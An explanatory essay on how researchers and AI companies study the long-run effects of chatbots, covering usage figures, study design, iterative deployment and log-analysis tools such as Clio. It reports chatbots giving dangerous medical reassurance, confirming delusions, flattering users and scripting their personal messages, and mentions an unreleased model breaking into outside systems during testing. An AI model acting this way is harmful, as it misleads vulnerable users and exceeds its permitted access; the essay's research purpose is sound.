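# Studying the Long-Run Effects of AI Chatbots While Hundreds of Millions Use Them

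## What is being studied, and why it takes years to see

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational AI that its maker offers for any task, from drafting a letter to talking through a divorce. Its replies are written by a language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text. Companies release these chatbots to the public while still studying their long-run effects, meaning changes in a person or a society that appear only after months or years of use. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, so no study can cover much more than four years of its use.

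### How many people use chatbots

At the start of December 2026, OpenAI said that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and that more than 100 million of them pay for it (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying Bloomberg). In February it had claimed 900 million weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, says that the Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year to pass one billion (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The table compares the companies' latest claims with estimates by Sensor Tower, a market research firm. Apart from the ChatGPT count, the table's figures come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

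| Chatbot | Company's own count | Sensor Tower's estimate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | over 1.2 billion a week, December 2026 | about 1.1 billion a month |
| Gemini (Google) | 1 billion a month, August 2026 | 662 million a month |
| Meta AI (Meta) | 1 billion a month, May 2025 | no figure given |
| Claude (Anthropic) | none published | about 245 million a month |
| Grok (xAI) | 117 million a month, March 2026 | no figure given |

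User counts depend on the period they cover. Someone who opens Gemini once in a month counts as a monthly user for that month, but as a weekly user in only one week and a daily user on only one day. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users is therefore a stricter claim than Google's billion monthly users. Daily users would be the most useful count for studying habit, but there is little public data on them. According to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year, but without a starting figure this doesn't give a total.

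All the user counts are the companies' own claims, and the companies choose what to include. The one billion "active users" that OpenAI announced on 31 July covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Google said its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users but gave no exact figure, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026). OpenAI gave the same figure of 1.2 billion in late September, November and December, which suggests a round number more than a new count each time.

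Outside estimates have the advantage of using the same method for every app. Sensor Tower's estimate for Gemini in May was about a quarter below the 900 million users that Google announced that month. Part of the gap may come from what counts as use, since Google has built Gemini into Android phones, where people can encounter it without seeking it out. The true count could also be higher or lower than Sensor Tower's estimate.

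Total user numbers overstate how much evidence there is about long use. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users today, but it had only about 100 million at the end of its first year, so at most one in twelve current weekly users can have used it every week since then. The rest started later or took breaks.

### How many ask about health, and how many want comfort

Hundreds of millions of people a week ask ChatGPT for health advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). OpenAI put the figure at 230 million in January 2026.

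Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that 40 million US adults a day use ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot that can read a user's medical records. That figure is more plausible as a count of people who ask the ordinary ChatGPT about health. ChatGPT Health was only a month old at the time, and when OpenAI launched it across the United States in July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) described feedback from "early testers". A similar figure appears in EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026), which reports an OpenAI estimate that US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about another person's healthcare in October 2026. This figure doesn't show how many people sent those messages, since one user can send many.

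Emotional use is harder to count. In September 2025, OpenAI reported in *How people are using ChatGPT* that most conversations concern everyday tasks. In the paper behind that announcement, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classed 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. Work-related requests fell from 51.6% of the total in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, and people now use ChatGPT more for chatting, according to Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*.

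The share of messages that are personal doesn't show how many people send them. If 1.9% of messages are personal, every user might send about one such message in fifty, or one user in fifty might send nothing else, and the second case would worry a psychologist far more. Some personal messages may also be counted in other categories. A man's request for help wording a letter to his estranged son may be counted as writing, and a widow's question about how to sleep may be counted as practical guidance. Even if only one weekly user in a hundred came to ChatGPT for comfort, that would be 12 million people.

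### Effects on the day and effects over years

Some harms are visible in the reply itself. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, gave ChatGPT Health a set of written patient cases, including one about a woman who was suffocating. In 84% of attempts, according to Digital Health, the program directed her to a future appointment she might not have lived to attend. Any doctor who reads that answer can immediately see that it is wrong. With a real patient, this would be an immediate effect, in which one bad answer to one question influences one decision.

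Harm from delayed care appears more slowly. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over advice from GPT-4o, one of the company's older models. According to the complaint, as described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026), Winters had dizziness and swings in blood pressure. ChatGPT allegedly called them "not something dangerous", advised him to stay in his recliner, and said he need not worry seriously unless he had eight to ten more episodes. He put off treatment for roughly six weeks and in July 2025 had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, which nearly killed him.

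These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Even if every quoted message is genuine, it is hard to know whether Winters would have gone to a doctor sooner without ChatGPT. Some people who don't use chatbots also put off seeing a doctor about frightening symptoms. Researchers can't compare Winters with a version of himself who never used ChatGPT, and most methods in this field are attempts to construct a substitute for that comparison.

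People who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot need it in order to feel well and are distressed when it is unavailable. This dependence may show only when the chatbot goes away. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. Some users publicly described their grief, and the company restored the old model to paying subscribers within days. A reviewer reading these users' earlier conversations one at a time might have found nothing to flag.

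Lost skill can also go unnoticed. A junior programmer who lets a chatbot find every bug for two years may produce good work throughout, and learn that she can't find one herself only when the service is down. Changes in relationships can be even harder to notice. A husband who takes each quarrel to a chatbot before he talks to his wife may come back calmer, which may help the marriage. Or after a year the couple may have stopped talking about anything difficult. The transcripts from the first week would look alike in both cases.

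### Why tests before release cannot answer this

Before a company releases a model, it asks the model questions and scores the replies. For its health feature, OpenAI had hundreds of physicians write realistic scenarios and scoring guides, SiliconANGLE reports. The Mount Sinai researchers, working outside the company, used a similar method after release, comparing nearly 1,000 replies across 60 cases with the judgement of three doctors on each case. Such tests are good at catching errors like the wrong answer about the suffocating woman. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. The objection has some force, but it applies to any set of written scenarios, including OpenAI's own.

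Each exchange in a test like this takes minutes. A tester can have a second model play the user for hundreds of turns, but that simulated user has no life outside the conversation. The test examines the model, not the person in whom a long-run effect would happen. If the complaint is right, Winters was injured because he stayed in his chair between messages. Testers can give the advice a low score, but the score doesn't show how many people would follow it, or for how long.

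People also change how they use chatbots over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users turn to it more often and for a wider range of tasks as time passes. Someone who asks for recipes in March may be asking about their marriage by December, and a test that samples only the first week of use will miss that change.

A company could in principle hold a model back, give it to two thousand volunteers and wait two years, but by then the model would be obsolete. Winters fell ill while using GPT-4o in the summer of 2025. When OpenAI launched its health feature a year later, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol. A two-year study of GPT-4o that began the week he collapsed would still be running now. Applying its findings to models that nobody in the study had used would involve some guesswork. The next version may not repeat a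 particular medical error, but people will probably still be drawn to a chatbot that responds patiently at 2 a.m.

So researchers have to study long-run effects after release, among people who already use the product for their own reasons, and those reasons cause most of the difficulty.

### One lonely person, every evening

Nadia, an invented example, is 31 and moved to a new city in the spring. In September she starts talking with a chatbot for an hour every evening. The following June she fills in a questionnaire that scores loneliness from 20 to 80, and she scores 50, well above the average for her age. Did the chatbot make her lonely?

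Perhaps the loneliness came first, and she turned to the chatbot because she knew nobody and had long evenings to fill. If so, her chatbot use is a symptom of loneliness, and taking the chatbot away would leave her just as lonely and with less to do.

Perhaps the chatbot caused it. In October a colleague invited her to a quiz night, and she stayed home because talking to the chatbot was easier. After she had declined three times, the colleague stopped inviting her.

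A third thing could also have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness. Suppose that Nadia's employer moved her to late shifts in September. She could no longer see people after work, which made her lonely, and she came home wide awake at eleven, when a chatbot was about the only company available. Her chatbot use and loneliness would then rise together without either causing the other. These explanations can also combine. Loneliness may start the habit, which may then deepen the loneliness.

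An observational study records what people do and how they fare, without assigning anyone to use or avoid a chatbot. Suppose researchers survey a thousand people in June and find that nightly chatbot users average 50 on a loneliness scale and everyone else averages 42. The chatbot may not have caused the eight-point gap. If the researchers had also surveyed the same people the previous August, before any of them used a chatbot nightly, they might have found the same gap between the future nightly users and everyone else. The gap would then be due to selection, a difference between the groups that existed before the nightly use but looks like its effect.

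Asking twice helps a lot, but it would not catch the late shifts, because they began in the same month as the chatbot use. Researchers can ask about working hours and compare only people on similar shifts, but they can only do this for causes they think of. Selection also affects comparisons of users across years. People aged 65 and over sent 0.9% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 and 2.7% in September 2026, according to Rijo's account of OpenAI's data. If users in 2026 were lonelier or less lonely than users in 2024, part of the difference would come from the change in who was using it.

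A randomised trial removes this problem. Researchers recruit a thousand people like Nadia who do not yet use a chatbot in the evening, and toss a coin to decide whether each person spends an hour with the chatbot every night or carries on as before. Because the coin toss is unrelated to shift work or shyness, both end up spread about evenly across the two groups, as do causes nobody thought to ask about. If the groups differ in June by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

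Trials are limited by what researchers can require of participants. Few volunteers will agree to chat for an hour a night for five years, and no ethics board would want to force them to if the researchers suspect harm. Researchers also can't keep the comparison group away from a product with 1.2 billion weekly users. If nightly chats raise loneliness scores by four points, and a quarter of the comparison group takes up nightly chats anyway, the measured difference will be about three points.

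Studies also lose participants between the start and the follow-up. This is called attrition, and it biases results most when the people who leave are the ones who were harmed. Suppose 100 people start in the chatbot group with an average score of 50. Sixty of them do well and fall to 44. The other forty get worse, rise to 60, and stop answering the researchers' emails. The true average in June is 50.4, slightly worse than at the start, but the sixty who remain show an improvement of six points. Company data can have the same problem. As Rijo notes, the usage figures that OpenAI publishes leave out anyone who has deleted an account, so they omit a person who quit because the habit had become frightening.

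The last choice is what the comparison group gets. Suppose the chatbot group improves by four points and a group on a waiting list improves by one. The difference may come from the chatbot, from the hour of structured activity, or from the researcher who rang every fortnight to ask how things were going. An active control deals with this by giving the comparison group some other plausible help, such as an hour of writing a diary or a regular call from a volunteer. A chatbot could easily do better than the diary and worse than the volunteer, and both results would be correct. Which one matters to Nadia depends on what she would otherwise have done with those evenings. If there was never going to be a volunteer, the waiting list may be the fairer comparison.

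## How AI companies run long-run research beside their products

Under a policy it calls "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases a model to the public, watches how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next model. In *Ten years*, an OpenAI anniversary essay, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the policy was controversial at first and has become the industry standard. Long-run research depends on some kind of release, because researchers can't study a year of chatbot use unless people have had access for a year.

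### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's first argument is that real use reveals things that testing can't. The company spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but still wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. That limit applies even more to long-run effects than to misuse.

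Releasing a chatbot makes the evidence possible, but somebody still has to collect it. Fraud tends to leave traces in a company's records. According to The Verge's feature *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Anthropic researchers searched usage data and found a network of bots that the company's automatic safety checks had missed. The bots were trying to write search-engine spam with the free version of Claude. A user who has stopped seeing her friends may leave no such trace, so the company will probably learn about it only by asking her and following up some months later.

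The second argument is that society needs time to adapt. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a gradual transition lets people try the technology, the economy adjust, and governments put regulation in place. Altman (2026) repeated in *Our principles* that society and technology "co-evolve". A gradual transition works only if the steps are slow enough for schools, courts and legislatures to react between them. Releasing a new model every few months gives the public plenty of experience with the technology but leaves legislatures very little time to respond. Scholars of technology law call this failure of institutions to keep up the pacing problem, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research that found generative AI has outpaced policy.

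OpenAI also argues that early mistakes do less harm, and it wants people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". This is a good argument about dangers that grow with a model's abilities, such as help with building a weapon, but long-run harm to users depends much more on how many users there are. If a model's tendency to flatter did lasting harm to one weekly user in 10,000, it would harm 10,000 of the 100 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the end of its first year. It would harm 120,000 of today's 1.2 billion, even if the model had improved in every other way.

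All this assumes that lessons from one model carry over to the next. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do cognitive tasks as well as people can, to arrive suddenly. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, instead describes AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questioned this approach in Nolan's (2025) *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said it works best with frequent releases and minor changes, and that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ a lot from earlier ones. OpenAI concedes part of this, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

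When a company makes small, frequent releases, someone who chats every night for a year may talk to four or five models. A year-long study therefore tests the company's product line more than any single model.

A company can also release a single model in stages, starting with a small group and checking the results before it widens access. If it chose the first group at random and made everyone else wait six months, the release would also be a randomised trial. A head start of a few weeks would be too short to show long-run effects.

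### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the technology policy researcher David Collingridge described a basic difficulty with this kind of learning. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

AI companies release models in steps to try to learn about their long-run effects sooner, but the use they learn from also makes people dependent on the models. GPT-4o is a small example. Users' grief at losing it was some of the clearest evidence of how attached they had become, and it also made the model hard to withdraw.

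Part of the companies' answer is that they are starting early. Researchers often studied smartphones, video games and social media only after these were part of everyday life, and Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a six-month study of about 2,000 Claude users, presents AI as a chance to start sooner. The study came out four years after ChatGPT, which is early by the calendar but not in Collingridge's sense, because more than a billion people a week were already using ChatGPT.

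The other part of the answer is to correct mistakes quickly. Altman wrote that OpenAI will make mistakes but "will learn quickly and course-correct". A chatbot company can replace a model overnight, but it can't so quickly undo the changes people have made because of it. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. If an accounting firm takes on no trainees for three years, it will be short of accountants with three years' experience, even if the model is replaced.

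Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. He wanted governance that adapts to new evidence, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes. For a chatbot, that could mean deciding before release what evidence would lead to a change, and keeping that change easy to make. For example, a company might tell users on the first day when it plans to retire a model.

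### Burden of proof and consent

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. In March 2025 the company described this as outsized caution from the days when it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, so it was an early case of iterative deployment. Sam Altman later called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but said it led the company to iterative deployment.

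Brundage's larger concern, Nolan reports, was that OpenAI seemed to be setting up a burden of proof under which critics need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before the company will slow down. Long-run harms would rarely meet that standard, since a harm that takes two years to appear is hardly ever imminent. But the same OpenAI document says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and Altman now promises to err on the side of caution and relax limits as evidence comes in. To find out which standard the company follows, one would need to look at a case where the evidence of harm was weak and the release was profitable.

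Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the risks of AI, went further and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". He overstated the case when he said that no other industry would be allowed to do it, since companies sold smartphones and video games without first studying years of use. But chatbot makers say they release models partly to learn, so "experiment" is a more natural word for what they do. Medical researchers tell people the purpose and risks of an experiment beforehand, and people can refuse to take part.

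The companies ask for consent to some of their research. Anthropic tells people before an interview how it will use their answers. A separate privacy notice says it may combine those answers with aggregated summaries of usage and compare what one person says in different studies over time. Participants consent to being interviewed, but they may have started the months of use discussed in the interview because they wanted help with something like a spreadsheet.

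OpenAI's broader reply is that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how it develops, and that using the products has brought people into that discussion more effectively than would have been possible otherwise. People probably judge a chatbot better after trying one. But having a say in AI's development doesn't mean being able to refuse its effects. For example, a graduate whose entry-level job no longer exists can't undo that by closing an account.

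A company could also point out that users are free to leave and that holding back a useful product has its own victims, such as a patient who can't get a doctor's appointment. This seems to me*—*

on balance*—*the companies' best reply, though it is weaker for users who have become dependent and can't easily leave.

### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic founded the Anthropic Institute, an internal research body that merges three teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what the company's models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effect on jobs and the economy. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, the Institute began with about 30 people. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads it.

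When Anthropic launched the Institute, it said the Institute has information that only the builders of advanced AI have, and promised to report on it candidly. Anthropic hired Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Hitzig's job is to connect the economic research to the training of models.

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team comes closest to studying how a year of nightly chats affects a person. The team says on its page, *Societal Impacts*, that it measures how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, and that Anthropic uses the findings to change its models and products. In its feature, The Verge found no direct counterpart at OpenAI, Meta or other rivals.

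The Institute published its research agenda on 7 May 2026. Anthropic (2026) divides it into four areas: economic diffusion, threats and resilience, "AI systems in the wild", and the use of AI to develop more AI. Most of the questions about long-run effects on people are in the third area, including what happens to a population's beliefs when a large share of its members consult the same few models, and how to detect a decline in critical thinking as people defer to AI. Under economic diffusion, the Institute asks how anyone will become an expert if AI takes over the junior tasks that experts used to learn from.

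These are good questions, but the agenda doesn't specify how long the studies will run or what results would count as bad news. None of its questions mentions loneliness, emotional dependence or medical advice, although Societal Impacts does study wellbeing. The Institute expects to revise this "living" agenda, so a copy saved now would let readers check later which questions the Institute dropped.

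Anthropic also lets some outsiders work with its data. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), a spring 2026 pilot let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude conversations, though they saw only aggregated results. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that would help people break its usage rules, but it could not block a finding for being inconvenient. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and hasn't decided how far to expand it.

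### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index repeatedly measures what people do with Claude. A program called a classifier sorts each conversation by the kind of work it involves and by whether the user hands over a whole task or works through it with Claude. In January 2026 Anthropic added five measures that it can repeat in each report: the complexity of the task, the skill it needs, its purpose, how much Claude decides alone, and whether Claude succeeds.

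Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses conversations sampled every day, whereas earlier reports each relied on a seven-day sample. The daily samples showed that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A sample from a single week can easily mislead, because some uses are seasonal. Tax questions, for example, were eight times as common around the American tax deadline in April as on an average day in May.

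The June report also linked the usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. Of these, 68% said they learn more with AI, and people who handed it the most tasks were about as likely to say so as everyone else. This is mildly reassuring about lost skills, but the answers were self-assessments, and Anthropic points out that skills can erode even while someone reports learning more. The sample was also unusual in that about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

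The Index's main weakness for long-run research is that it tracks conversations rather than people. Claude's early users were highly technical, while its newest users bring tasks from lower-paid work. If the average task becomes simpler from one report to the next, the cause may be the arrival of new users rather than a change in existing ones. Surveying the same people again next year would help to separate the two explanations.

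Anthropic also combines the Index with other sources. Its *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compares interview answers with the share of each occupation's tasks for which people use Claude. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, the proportion of people who saw a threat to their own job was 1.3 points higher. This shows that people's worries roughly follow Claude's use, but not that the worries will come true. The economics team has also built a model of the American economy in 2030, described in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, and funds outside research.

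### OpenAI and the other companies

OpenAI's best-known work of this kind is a 2025 paper on how people use ChatGPT, written by Chatterji, then the company's chief economist, with the Harvard economist David Deming and others. The company's later figures on what people ask for form a repeated series similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI has also worked with the MIT Media Lab on a trial of chatbot use and loneliness. In October 2025 it set up a council of eight outside experts to advise it on wellbeing, though OpenAI makes the decisions. Later that year it offered up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health.

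Microsoft researchers have sorted 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot by occupation, much as Anthropic does for the Index. In 2024, Google DeepMind published a book-length paper on the ethics of AI assistants. It discusses trust and emotional attachment, but mostly analyzes possible risks rather than studying users over time.

The studies at Anthropic and OpenAI cover very different lengths of time.

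| Research | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT requests | messages | July 2024 to September 2026 |
| Anthropic's wellbeing study | about 2,000 people | six months |
| Outside researchers' pilot at Anthropic | about 250,000 conversations per group | April and May 2026 |
| OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial | about 1,000 people | four weeks |
| Anthropic's survey linked to usage | about 9,700 people | about three weeks of usage |

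The only data series here that runs for more than a year counts messages. The longest study of people lasted six months, which is long enough to see a habit form but probably too short to see how that habit affects a marriage or a career. Both companies publish results openly, and Anthropic has released the aggregated data from the outside researchers' pilot. But the companies also own the underlying conversations and decide who may study them, which is a conflict of interest.

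### Who can hold back a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out a procedure for delaying a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework was still the basis for managing its most serious risks. The procedure applies to models with dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in improving AI itself, so it would not cover a model that slowly made its users lonelier.

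OpenAI does sometimes accept delay. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began rewriting the framework because an unreleased model had got into outside computer systems during testing. That is a much more sudden problem than any long-run effect on users.

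Anthropic says the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". It cites research on cyber threats that contributed to Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. The company also expects the Institute's work to become an important input for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. The Trust's members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The Trust has influence because it appoints members of Anthropic's board, but it is free to ignore the Institute's research, and the published agenda gives the Institute no vote on releases.

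Even with a vote on releases, researchers would struggle to delay a model over its long-run effects, since nobody can measure those before release. A company could, however, agree in advance which findings about the current model would delay the next one.

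## Learning from conversation logs

Chatbot companies store their users' conversations, which gives them a far larger record of chatbot use than any survey could collect. The conversations are very private, with many about symptoms, debts and marital quarrels, and no team of people could read more than a small fraction of them, so the companies use programs to do nearly all the reading.

Researchers usually start with a random sample of conversations. A program removes names, addresses and other personal details, and a classifier labels each conversation, for example by topic or by whether the user seems distressed. The researchers group the labels and read a subset of the conversations to see how often they agree with the classifier. Then they publish summary statistics, such as the share of conversations about health, and keep the conversations private.

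The results depend heavily on what the researchers count. Suppose one man sends ChatGPT 300 messages about his divorce, spread over 20 conversations, while 99 other people each send one message asking for a recipe. Divorce then accounts for 1% of users, 17% of conversations and 75% of messages.

### How Anthropic's system works

In Anthropic's system, Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), a language model reads each conversation and records a few attributes, such as topic and language, leaving out private details (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). If Nadia, the invented newcomer to the city, wrote that her colleague Priya no longer invites her to the quiz at the Crown, the model might record that the user feels left out by a colleague.

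Another program turns each note into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then groups notes with similar embeddings, so Nadia's note might be grouped with several hundred others about loneliness at work. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary. Finally, Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse from broad headings to narrow ones.

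Clio has several safeguards to protect people's privacy. The model leaves private details out of both the notes and the group summaries, and Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper on extracting private information from summaries like these, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. Finally, a model grades each summary from 1 (direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (general details only), and Clio removes groups that still reveal something private. Tamkin and colleagues tracked 5,000 real conversations through these steps and found no private information in the remaining groups. They don't offer a mathematical guarantee of anonymity, which is hard to give for summaries in ordinary prose.

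The minimum group size makes rare harms harder to study. If only 30 people in a sample develop the same delusion, Clio may discard their conversations or merge them into a broader group without the analyst knowing.

To test accuracy, the Clio team generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But this test covered only sorting by topic, which is much easier than telling a user who enjoys Claude's company from one who can't cope without it. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a company can afford to repeat one often.

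OpenAI's usage researchers choose their categories beforehand. A tool called Privacy Filter removes personal details, and classifiers then assign each message to a category. Predefined categories make it easy to compare one year with the next, but they won't reveal a use that nobody thought of, whereas Clio's grouping can.

### How much chatbot use is emotional

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and classified one message from each. OpenAI announced the study as covering 1.5 million conversations, perhaps because the paper also uses a sample of 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users.

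Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later, mostly because existing users changed what they asked for, and less because new users had different needs. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for another 0.4%. When the researchers sorted messages by what the user wanted, they classed 11% as "expressing", meaning the user shared views or feelings without asking for anything. The emotional share could therefore be 2% or several times that, depending on the label.

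These figures are far below what some people expected. Chatterji and colleagues contrast them with a 2025 ranking that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Its author collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them with a serious personal problem than about one that helped with a routine task.

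But OpenAI's sample probably errs in the other direction. It leaves out deleted conversations, people under 18, people who weren't logged in, and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used to train OpenAI's models. Someone who tells ChatGPT about an affair has more reason than most to opt out or delete the conversation. According to Thoughtful Technologist's newsletter article *How People Use ChatGPT*, the researchers also checked their classifiers against human raters on only 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the raters often disagreed with one another.

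Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) measures emotional use in about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. It defines a conversation as affective if the user engages Claude in a personal exchange out of emotional or psychological need, for example by seeking relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. After removing requests to produce content, such as stories and blog posts, the researchers found 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

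The definition leaves out many conversations that matter to users. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes a second classifier that flagged conversations based only on whether they were emotionally significant to the user. Of the flagged conversations, 14% fell outside every affective category. Many of these were requests for medical information, so someone who asks whether a lump is cancer may not count as an affective user.

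Anthropic also found that people's language became slightly more positive between the first three and last three messages of an affective conversation. This is weak evidence that they felt better, because people tend to open with the problem and move on to solutions, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic also instructed its classifier to ignore the subject and rate only the tone. The instructions included "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive statement, though a psychiatrist would be unlikely to consider it a sign of improvement.

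None of this shows whether many people confide in chatbots a little or a few people confide a lot. OpenAI's other log study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, comes closest to answering this. It covers more than 3 million conversations, on which 25 classifiers made about 36 million judgements. OpenAI announced it as a study of "nearly 40 million" interactions, which is much closer to the number of judgements than of conversations. Five of the classifiers tested for broad themes such as loneliness and dependence, and 20 for specific signs, such as the user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name.

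Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations. So at least among heavy voice users, emotional use is concentrated in a few people, and an average over all users would hide them.

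The researchers also checked their classifiers against a survey of users. They received 4,076 replies and could match about 400 of them to conversations. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This shows that the labels follow something the users themselves recognise, though it doesn't prove that any particular label was right.

### Disempowerment

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how conversations with AI might disempower people. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values are, so they measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation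 could plausibly have one of these effects.

The researchers started with 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out those with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The table combines the paper's descriptions with rates from Anthropic's accompanying summary.

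| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

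Severe cases occurred in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, and mild ones in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

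In one group of conversations, Claude wrote people's romantic messages word for word, including emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before replying. The users came back each time for the next line. They had asked for the scripts and mostly accepted them, so Claude wasn't pushing anyone into this. Some later regretted it, and one complaint about a message already sent was "it wasn't me".

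Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the rise continued over several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. Personal topics also became more common, though the rates rose within those topics too.

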